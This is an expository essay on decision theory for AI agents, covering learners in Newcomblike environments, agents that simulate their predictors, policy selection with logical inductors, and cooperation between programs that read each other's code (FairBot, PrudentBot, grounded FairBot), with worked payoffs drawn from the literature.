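Most learning agents estimate the value of each action and then favour the one with the highest estimate. This works if an action's reward does not depend on how likely the agent was to take it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied what happens when it does. In one of their examples, a driverless car chooses each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style. In a trial where other drivers don't know the day's style, careful driving may look better. But if other drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, some will cut in front of it.

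Bell and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy, if its value estimates become accurate and it ends up taking the actions with the highest estimates. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available to an agent that follows that policy. If another action were better, the learner would eventually notice and change its behaviour. A ratifiable policy exists if rewards change smoothly with the agent's probabilities. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as the existence proof for reflective oracles does.

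In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city it expects the agent to visit. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If the agent is more likely to visit one city, the other is safer, so the only ratifiable policy (one the agent has no reason to change once it has adopted it) is to choose each city with probability one half. This is also the best policy, and it earns 5 on average.

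Some learners can't settle on even odds between the two cities. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from a small probability of a random choice. On any given day it is nearly certain to visit one particular city, and Death knows which, so it earns almost nothing. It may switch between the cities and visit them equally often over the years, but being unpredictable requires even odds on each occasion.

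A softmax learner gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and the temperature $\beta$ falls over time. If the estimates are 6 and 5, the better action has probability 73% at temperature 1 and more than 99.99% at temperature 0.1. The learner can keep mixing actions at low temperatures if the estimates stay very close together. Bell and colleagues tested this on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Across at least 20,000 runs per cooling schedule, the learner reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

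The ratifiable policy isn't always the best one. In the uneven game, suppose the predictor doesn't know the agent's exact probabilities. It runs a copy of the agent once, with the copy making its own random choices, and lays the opposite of what the copy lays. If the agent lays heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $0.9(1-q)$ and tails is worth $0.3q$. These are equal at $q = 0.75$, the only ratifiable policy, where the agent earns 0.225. A fair coin would earn 0.3, but a learner would move away from it because heads would then be worth 0.45 and tails only 0.15. As the learner shifted towards heads, the predictor would shift towards tails. Against the predictor that knew the exact probabilities, the only ratifiable policy was the safe one of laying heads 25% of the time, so a learner's success can depend on how the predictor makes its forecasts.

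Other problems can prevent a learner's policy from ever converging. Bell and colleagues constructed one with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. When a softmax learner comes close to that policy, its experience tends to push it away. Bell and colleagues prove that, under a condition that slowly cooling softmax learners satisfy, the learner's policy converges with probability zero.

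These learners have trouble because they assign values to individual actions, even though the reward depends on the whole policy. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that learn to predict a policy's reward directly. In principle these methods avoid the problem, just as giving each biased coin its own value would for Hibbard's agent, but it is not yet clear whether they are practical.

### When randomising does not help

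Randomising is useless if the predictor can predict the random numbers. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent that learns only the probabilities gains nothing, but one that can predict the robot's random number generator wins every time. Hibbard calls an agent's situation hopeless if it has no private values, and says that contests with an infallible predictor, such as Newcomb's problem, are irrelevant to designing agents for the real world.

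Choosing randomly can also lower an agent's reward. In a version of rock-paper-scissors from Bell and colleagues, the opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An agent that chooses each move equally often averages (1 + 0 − 10) / 3 = −3. An agent that always plays rock always draws, and no policy can do better, because the agent wins and loses equally often under any policy. But rock isn't ratifiable. Paper looks better against an opponent that always plays rock, but once the agent switches to paper, the opponent does too, and scissors looks better. In the experiments, epsilon-greedy learners kept cycling through the actions, and the cycles grew longer over time. Softmax learners also seemed unable to settle, although Bell and colleagues have not proved this.

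An agent may even want others to predict it. Suppose two players who follow the same policy each choose A or B, and get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B and 0 otherwise. If they always choose A, each gets 2. If each independently chooses A with probability one third, which is also ratifiable, each averages only two thirds.

The same issue arises when one player must trust another whose interests conflict with theirs. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, an investor decides whether to lend money to a robot that acts for its owner. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, the investor loses $100,000 and the owner gains $100,000. An investor with no way to predict the robot refuses to lend, and both sides get nothing. In a variant of the example, the investor can pay $2,000 to analyse the robot before deciding.

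If the analysis reveals exactly what the robot will do, the two sides can reach an equilibrium in which the owner sends a robot that defects only 2% of the time. The investor pays for the analysis 80% of the time and otherwise lends without it. On average, the investor gains 17.6 and the owner gains 20.

If the robot can randomise in ways the analysis can't predict, this cooperation breaks down. An investor who has paid for the analysis will still lend to a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, so the owner has no reason to send one that always cooperates. The same reasoning applies at 98%, and so on down to about 83%, where the investor gains nothing on average by lending. The investor then can't recover the cost of the analysis and stops paying for it. Without the analysis, the owner has no reason to send a cooperative robot, so the investor refuses to lend. The owner would have been better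 off with a robot that the investor could predict completely.

A more cautious option for the investor can partly restore trust. Suppose a partial loan brings each side 10 if the robot cooperates, while if it defects, the investor loses only 25, which the owner gains. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, the investor prefers the partial loan, which is worth less to the owner. The owner therefore has a reason not to let cooperation fall below that level, where a full loan is still worth about 5.9 to the investor, enough to cover the cost of the analysis. Kovařík and colleagues show that in the resulting equilibrium the owner still occasionally sends a robot that always defects, but both sides gain if the analysis is cheap enough.

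## What goes wrong when an agent can simulate the one predicting it?

An agent that simulates its predictor learns the prediction before it acts, and then has no reason to take the action that would have led to a favourable prediction. A predictor that foresees this makes an unfavourable prediction. The agent can therefore end up with less than a similar agent too slow to run the simulation. It can avoid the loss by choosing a policy before it works out the prediction, but nobody has found a general rule for how early it should choose.

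### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A player sees two closed boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the second. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the second box only if it expected the player to leave the first. In Aaronson's version in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the predictor has played hundreds of times and never been wrong.

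| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because in either column taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one. An evidential decision theorist takes one, because the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, agents who take one box average $900,000 and those who take both average $101,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

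### A powerful agent and a modest predictor

Gary Drescher proposed the "agent simulates predictor" problem in 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev wrote it up in 2011. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, without running the agent's program. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's program in full.

Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory, which values an action by what would follow logically if the agent's program chose it. In the original problem this agent takes one box, because the forecast depends on the same program. The simulation changes its reasoning:

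1. The agent runs the predictor and learns the forecast, which now has probability 1.
2. Supposing that it takes one action or the other no longer affects that probability. Both boxes hold $1,000 more than one, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor doesn't know what the simulation will show, but it can tell that the agent will take both boxes in either case. It leaves the second box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000. Its simulation correctly showed a predictor making a correct forecast.

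An agent of the same design that was too slow to run the predictor would take one box, and the predictor would expect it to. It would get $1,000,000, so the extra computing power costs the faster agent $999,000. An evidential agent loses the same way, because learning its own action can't change a probability of 1.

Running the predictor has the same effect as making the boxes out of glass. A player who can see inside needs a policy that gives a choice for each thing it might see, and there are four such policies:

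| Policy | Correct forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Both | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor forecast | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The first policy is best unless the predictor responds to the fourth by forecasting one box more than 99.9% of the time. The agent goes wrong by choosing its action after learning the forecast, even though the forecast depended on its whole policy.

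Drescher distilled the problem from games that Wei Dai and others had discussed. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* repeats the rules of a related bargaining game between a human and an agent that can simulate the human. Each player writes a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who knows about the simulation can write 9, because the agent will foresee the 9 and can do no better than write 1.

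### The version with proofs

In Slepnev's formal version, both sides search for proofs. A later variant uses two theories, ordinary arithmetic and set theory, and compares two cases that differ in which side has the stronger axioms and which side can search further. Set theory proves that arithmetic is sound, meaning that whatever arithmetic proves is true, but arithmetic can't prove even that set theory is consistent. Arithmetic can still establish the output of any program that finishes, by going through the computation step by step.

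The agent works down the list of payoffs from $1,001,000 to $0. For each, it looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to that payoff, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the second box if it proves that the agent takes one box.

In the first case, the agent uses set theory but considers only proofs up to a fixed length. The predictor uses arithmetic and can search for as long as it needs.

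1. The agent's search is finite, so arithmetic can prove how it ends, and the predictor will find that proof.
2. The agent's theory proves that arithmetic is sound. It can therefore prove that the predictor will forecast one box exactly when the agent takes one.
3. It follows that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, because it would act on such a proof, the predictor would foresee this, and the actual payoff would contradict the proof.
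4. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

In the second case, the predictor uses set theory up to the fixed length, and the agent uses arithmetic but searches much further.

1. The agent can prove how the predictor's search ends by running it.
2. If the second box is full, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, which is first on its list. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both leads to $1,000 and taking one leads to $0. It takes both boxes either way.
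3. Set theory has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the second box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

The agent with the longer search earns less. It correctly proves that taking one box leads to $0, but the box is empty only because the agent takes both. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* reaches the same two results with oracles instead of limited searches, so the results don't depend on exact proof lengths.

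One could defend the second agent by saying that it has no proof that the predictor's theory is consistent, and so no proof that the predictor is reliable. The two sides can't both have such a proof about each other, though it may seem unfair to give the predictor the better axioms. If each side's theory proved the other's consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both would be inconsistent.

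### The limited predictor problem

In a related problem, the predictor does simulate the agent, but only for $N$ steps. If the agent has not finished by then, the predictor assumes it will take both boxes, so the agent loses by thinking for too long. In Drescher's problem, the agent can run the predictor and still get the million, as long as it ignores the result.

A program that takes one box without any reasoning would solve the limited predictor problem, but it would be useless for anything else. A general program, which reads a description of its world and works out the best action, can also solve the problem if it has a halting oracle. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes an agent that uses the oracle to find out what a formal theory can prove. The agent first checks whether the theory proves that it will not take some action, and if so it takes that action. A sound theory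 can therefore never prove that the agent will avoid an action, which protects the agent from misleading conclusions about actions it is certain not to take. The agent then compares the payoffs that the theory proves for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. Since the oracle answers instantly, the agent can prove that it will finish quickly. If $N$ is large enough, it can also prove that the predictor will see it finish, so it takes one box.

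Without an oracle, a general program usually fails. Suppose $N$ is a typical 100-bit number that has no shorter description. The predictor's program has to contain $N$, and any proof about the world has to quote that program, so the proof is longer than 100 bits. There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits, which is more than $N$, so an agent that searches through proofs in order of length will run out of time before it reaches the right one.

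The program can succeed if $N$ is enormous but has a short description, such as a tower of exponents. It then searches for proofs about its running time as well as its action, of the form "if I choose action $a$ within $t$ steps, the payoff is $u$". In one version, the number of steps is doubly exponential in the length of the proof. The predictor must be able to run for even longer, so this solution works only in principle.

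### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Several proposals keep the proof-based design and try to make the agent decide sooner:

- The agent could stop its search early. It might then prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will find a short proof of this and fill the second box. But to recognise when to stop, it needs a moment at which the predictor can still prove what it will do and the agent can already prove that the predictor makes no mistakes. A version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs makes it very unlikely that such a moment exists.
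- The agent could take the length of its own proofs into account, and discover that any long proof leads to at most $1,000. The standard design has no way to use this discovery, because it acts on the highest payoff it can prove.
- The agent could contradict any short proof of the forecast, so that the forecast stays open while its connection with the action remains provable. But a full simulation of the predictor is itself a proof of the forecast, so the agent must decide before its search gets that far.
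- The agent could assign a probability to the predictor's axioms being consistent. If it is nearly sure that it will take one box, however, it may treat taking both as evidence that the predictor has made a mistake and filled the second box. The method then works only for an agent that doesn't trust itself much, and in tasks with many steps such distrust does harm.

Logical inductors, whose beliefs are prices in a market that improves every day, offer more room. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes an agent that must act on day $n$ but uses the prices of a much earlier day, $f(n)$, to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices of day $n$ and returns an action:

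$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\big[\,u \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi\,\big], \qquad a = \pi^*(\mathbb{P}_n)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}$ is the early market's expectation, $u$ is the agent's utility and $\mathbb{P}_n$ is the later market. The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random, so that it learns what each one leads to.

Suppose the agent chooses its policy on day 10, the predictor makes its forecast on day 100, and the agent acts on day 1,000. The agent can calculate the forecast exactly on day 1,000 but not on day 10. By day 10, though, it may already have learned that such predictors are usually right, in which case it expects more from a policy of taking one box. By day 100 the predictor has had time to work out which policy the agent chose, so it fills the second box. An inductor can do this but a proof-based agent can't, because the inductor learns from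 experience to trust stronger proof systems without having to prove them consistent.

The agent can even exploit a careless predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take one box just over 95% of the time and earn up to $50 more on average than if it always took one box. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent does best by always taking one box.

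### How early should the agent commit?

The agent must choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs, but early enough that it doesn't know the forecast. If it chooses on day 10, when the market gives the predictor only a 40% chance of being right, it will decide to take both boxes. By day 50 it may have learned that the predictor is right 99% of the time, but it has already chosen. If it had waited until day 100, it could already have known the forecast. If the predictor made its forecast on day 5, the agent would have no good time to choose.

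An agent that chooses its policy early can still use what it learns later. For example, the policy can be to take one box from a predictor and otherwise do whatever looks best on day 1,000. But the choice of policy relies on the early market's estimates of how best to use later knowledge, and those estimates may be poor. Demski notes that a clever policy might have the agent look for better policies and copy them, but the agent isn't guaranteed to choose such a policy.

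Other problems require the agent to choose its policy at a different time. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100 because some remote digit of π is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent it expected to hand over the $100. Before the agent knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that chooses its policy on day 10 will pay if the day-10 market can't yet work out the digit. If the digit is easier to work out, the agent would have to choose its policy earlier, when its beliefs are worse, in order to pay.

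In an extreme case from the same post, a creator runs an agent only if it predicts that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to not existing. It has to choose its policy before it knows that it exists, which is impossible if it knows this from the start through its axioms or senses.

Commenting on the post, Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier market decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra levels protect better against learning too much but also give more power to markets with very little information. Soto thinks no general solution can exist, because markets with too little information and markets with too much differ only in how long they have run. A designer can choose a good time only with some knowledge of the problems the agent will face. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look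 for such problems from the start and commit as soon as it found one, but Demski answered that the first prices are too poor for the agent to detect them.

That makes the choice of timing a practical matter, which is why Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick". *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent could disregard what it has learned more fully than this.

Choosing early can also backfire when both sides do it. In the bargaining game, the human gains by settling on 9 before the agent has decided. If the agent has also settled on 9, the total is 18 and neither gets anything.

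Policy selection fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, no matter when the agent chooses its policy. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses only as a random experiment. If the agent could prove that crossing ends badly, it would cross only as an experiment, and crossing would then end badly. So the agent can prove that if there is a proof that crossing ends badly, crossing does end badly. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing ends badly, so it doesn't cross. Choosing the policy on an earlier day only delays when the early market finds this argument. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to go bankrupt because of the proof.

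### Deciding in the middle of deliberation

Both policy selection and the proof-based designs fix in advance when the agent decides. An agent could instead be free to decide at any point while it is still thinking. A slower predictor could then follow the early part of its deliberation and see it commit to taking one box, even if the agent later calculated the forecast.

The agent needs some way to discover that committing early helps. It could spend the first part of its time on smaller practice problems of the same kind, in which two programs read each other's code and then play. There it might notice that agents that decide early do well against predictors. If it notices this only after the predictor has stopped following its computation, it can do no better than take both boxes.

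The agent could also learn this from real encounters. Suppose the predictor can simulate the agent correctly as long as the agent runs no programs that need a lot of computation. After many rounds, the agent may learn that when it avoids such programs and takes one box, it finds a million dollars. It then has a reason not to simulate the predictor, and doesn't need a special rule about timing.

Repetition makes the original problem easier too. If the predictor forecasts whatever the agent did in the previous round, taking both boxes gains $1,000 in this round and costs at least $999,000 in the next. But an agent that knows which round is the last has no reason to take one box in it. A predictor that foresees this will leave the second box empty in the last round whatever the agent did before. That removes the reason to take one box in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first.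 An agent that expects to face a predictor only once can't rely on repetition, though it could still learn from practice problems.

Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also argue that a decision takes time, comparing it to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball has left. They argue that a rational player's intentions fit together over time, so the choice and the forecast have a common cause in the player's earlier state of mind. They conclude that the standard argument for taking both boxes is mistaken. Their argument suits a player who settles on an intention before the forecast, but it is less useful for an agent that has already read the forecast and never formed such an intention.

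### The case for taking both boxes

On the causal view, the agent in Drescher's problem makes no mistake when it acts. It knows that the second box is already empty, whereas a player in the ordinary problem can only suspect this. Leaving the first box would mean getting nothing instead of $1,000. The agent is unlucky to have met a predictor that penalises its kind of reasoning, just as it would be unlucky to meet one that penalised agents for not choosing by alphabetical order.

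In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, Pollock (2010) argues that the standard arguments on both sides are incomplete and that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles of rational choice. Pollock claims that considering how the predictor makes its prediction gives a more complete argument, which supports a form of causal decision theory. Drescher's agent is well placed to consider this, since it can run the predictor's program.

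*Two-boxing is irrational* argues for taking one box, but says that many philosophers, perhaps most who have considered the question, agree that taking both is the only rational choice. A player who expects to take both boxes can justify it only by the aim of getting more than they would have by taking one, and the paper rejects this justification.

The disagreement is narrower for someone who designs agents. A causal decision theorist who writes the agent's program before the predictor examines it should make the agent take one box, because the program then causes the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make a similar distinction for two copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who could change one copy's program after the copying should make it defect, but someone writing the program that both copies will run should not.

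They also describe a blackmailer who can predict what a trading agent will do. The blackmailer will release a computer virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay $100 million to avoid the $150 million loss it would cause. A causal agent pays once the virus is out, so the blackmailer releases it. An agent whose policy is to refuse never gets the demand. Paying is sensible once the virus is out, but a designer should still prefer the agent that refuses.

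There is a separate dispute about whether Drescher's problem is a fair test. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a forum discussion, opens by arguing that a fair problem rewards an agent only for what it chooses, whereas here the predictor's accuracy depends on how complicated the agent's program is. One reply imagines a long series of such problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor. The predictor eventually learns how the agent behaves, whatever the agent's program looks like, so the agent's reward depends only on its policy. This is a good answer for the series, but it doesn't settle the case of a single encounter. Another participant sees little use in classifying problems as fair, and would look for the decision theory that does best on the problems agents are likely to face.

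Taking one box in Newcomb's problem pays more on average even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, so Hibbard's reason for dismissing the problem, that no real predictor is infallible, doesn't hold. Drescher's predictor also has less computing power than the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers make the same move they predict, the agent does better on average by cooperating, as it would if the other player were probably its twin.

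## Can agents with limited computing time cooperate by reading each other's programs?

Agents with limited computing time can cooperate by reading each other's programs, even if they meet only once. An agent can look for a proof that the other will cooperate, or it can run the other's program and copy its move. Proof search can work between programs written in very different ways, but it may take longer than any computer could run. Simulation takes much less computation, though it becomes harder with three or more players. Both methods assume that each agent runs the code it shows.

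### Programs that recognise their copies

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players submit programs instead of moves. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs its player's move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

A program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit this program. Preston McAfee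 and J. V. Howard described the same program in the 1980s.

Checking whether another program's text is identical to one's own takes very little computing, but if two programs cooperate only when their texts match, an extra comment in one makes both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, liken a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could list other acceptable texts, but would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

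It would be better to look at what the other program does, but if each program runs the other and copies its move, neither finishes. Tennenholtz's model allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allowed general programs and made payoffs shrink as programs used more computing time.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If FairBot can prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

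It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, $\Box A$ means that the theory proves $A$. The theory can then prove each of these lines:

1. $\Box B \rightarrow A$ and $\Box A \rightarrow B$. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, which follows from their programs.
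2. $(\Box A \land \Box B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$. This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (\Box A \land \Box B)$. A proof that both cooperate also yields a proof about each one.
4. $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. $A \land B$. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves line 4 also proves this.

A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so each FairBot finds it and cooperates. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs in general, but it helps here because the agents make the statement that both cooperate true by acting on its proof.

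The argument depends only on what the programs do, so the FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use theories that contradict each other, as long as both include a common part strong enough for the argument.

### Searches with a fixed limit

No program can decide in general whether a proof exists, so FairBot in this form could not run on a computer. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that tries every proof of up to $k$ characters and defects if none works. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do. At first, all of them either gave the wrong answer or supported the right one with an invalid argument. The usual mistake was to expect each copy to wait for the other until both searches ran out.

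Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Write $\Box_n \varphi$ for the statement that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters, and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. If the theory proves, for all $k$, that

$$\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k),$$

then there is some threshold above which it proves $p(k)$ for every $k$. For two FairBots with limit $k$, $p(k)$ is the statement that they cooperate, and $f(k)$ is $k$. If a proof of $p(k)$ fits within the limit, they find it and cooperate, so the formula holds.

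The theorem requires a theory that can write a number $k$ in roughly $\log k$ symbols, as binary notation does. The theory may use abbreviations for long expressions, and it must be able to verify its own proofs in few characters. Let $E(n)$ be the number of characters it needs to prove that a proof of $n$ characters exists. The limit $f(k)$ on proof length must grow faster than $E$ of any fixed multiple of $\log k$.

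Under these conditions, one general argument of fixed length covers every $k$. Applying it to a particular limit mainly requires writing down that limit. Doubling the limit adds one binary digit to the number but doubles the space available for the proof, so the proof fits once the limit is large enough. Below the threshold, the proof may not fit, and if it doesn't, the FairBots defect.

Critch expected $E(n)$ to be roughly proportional to $n$ in a well-designed system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a specific version of arithmetic and shows that this bound is enough. A computer has checked the proofs. If $E(n)$ really grew that fast, the threshold could be enormous, since $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ stays below $k$ only once $k$ passes about $3 \times 10^{32}$. $E(n)$ may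 grow far more slowly, but the theorem shows only that a threshold exists.

Even a modest limit makes the search impractical, as it does for AIXI*tl*, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. A designer could have FairBot try the most promising proofs first, which might make cooperation quick. But FairBot would still have to finish the search before defecting.

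Critch proved that two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, provided their search limits are large enough. The programs can have different limits and even different designs. Each program's limit must increase with the length of the other's text, because a proof about a program has to refer to that text.

A causal decision theorist might object that FairBot makes a mistake by cooperating once it has found its proof. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time, one printing "defect" at that point could no longer affect what the other prints. Critch replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so the gain from defecting is never available. As in Newcomb's problem, the objection also doesn't apply to the designer's choice of program.

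### When a proof depends on a failed search

If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects, two copies of it will defect against each other when their search limits are large enough, even though this rule seems more generous than FairBot's. Each copy looks for a proof that the other defects, and finds one by the same argument from Löb's theorem that lets FairBots prove cooperation. The outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove, not on what they do when they find no proof.

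*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) left open what happens when this program meets FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem with a symmetry argument. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's text produces the other program. In the version of arithmetic they use, the same exchange turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates, whatever their shared search limit.

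FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could earn 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects.

To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would find no proof that the defector cooperates. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove this, because doing so would prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore does its second check with an extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. With this axiom and unlimited proof searches, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

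Limited searches cause a new problem, because proving that a search fails can take more characters than the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that looks for a proof, within $k$ characters, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would then be false. The program therefore defects. Any proof that the search fails, including the step to "so the program defects", must be longer than $k$ characters, because otherwise the search would have found it.

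It is not known whether the proofs PrudentBot needs would fit within the computing limit. If they do, limited PrudentBots that use the same limit for both checks will cooperate with each other and with FairBot. If they don't, these programs will defect against each other. A program may then lose the benefits of cooperation because it can't complete a proof that another program's search fails, even though both would cooperate if the proofs fit.

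### Cooperation by simulation

Simulation can work if the chain of programs running each other is certain to end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, achieves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the result. It resembles tit for tat, but it copies the other program's move in the simulation instead of its move in the previous round. Oesterheld later called it the $\varepsilon$-grounded Fair Bot, or grounded FairBot.

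Suppose two copies meet and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Each run has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chain, so a chain contains ten runs on average, including the first. The last run cooperates outright and every earlier run copies it, so both players always cooperate. The same result follows from the probability $p$ that a copy cooperates, which must satisfy

$$p = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,p.$$

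The only solution is $p = 1$. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, any $p$ would satisfy the equation, and the chain would never end.

When the grounded FairBot meets an unconditional defector, it cooperates one time in ten. The defector averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. The grounded FairBot averages 0.9 instead of 1, a small loss in exchange for not having to search through proofs.

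A larger $\varepsilon$ shortens the chains but makes the program easier to exploit. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld uses a dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4, and two grounded FairBots are in equilibrium for any positive $\varepsilon$ up to two thirds. If the lone defector gets 5 instead, the limit is one third. For example, with that payoff and an $\varepsilon$ of one half, a program that tossed a coin to choose its move would average 3.125, because the grounded FairBot would cooperate with it three quarters of the time.

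The chain has no maximum length, so an agent with a deadline may run out of time. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, about one chain in 200 is longer than 50 runs. If the rules count an unfinished program as defecting, two copies with time for only 50 runs will occasionally fail to cooperate. The program may also take a very long time if it simulates a program that searches for proofs.

Given enough time, the two approaches are compatible. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the grounded FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. The theory can therefore prove that if the grounded FairBot provably cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the grounded FairBot provably cooperates, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot needs an adjustment, because the grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with an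 unconditional defector. PrudentBot must accept a proof that the other program defects against such a defector often enough, and with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the required frequency can be at most 90%. Programs that demand identical code remain incompatible with all of these.

### Three or more players

In a game with three players, a program may need to simulate both of the others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show why the grounded FairBot can't simply do this. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow, and the process finishes only one time in nine.

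Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If there are none, it moves at once. If there are three, it simulates every program, including itself, with one, two and three numbers removed from the start of the sequence. The simulated programs have lower counts, so the process must end. The result is like a repeated game in which each program sees the earlier rounds and can punish whoever defected first.

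If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the programs finish with probability one but repeat the same simulations so often that their expected running time is infinite. Storing each result and reusing it makes the expected time finite. If the programs' rules for responding to earlier rounds are quick to compute, the expected time grows no faster than a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.

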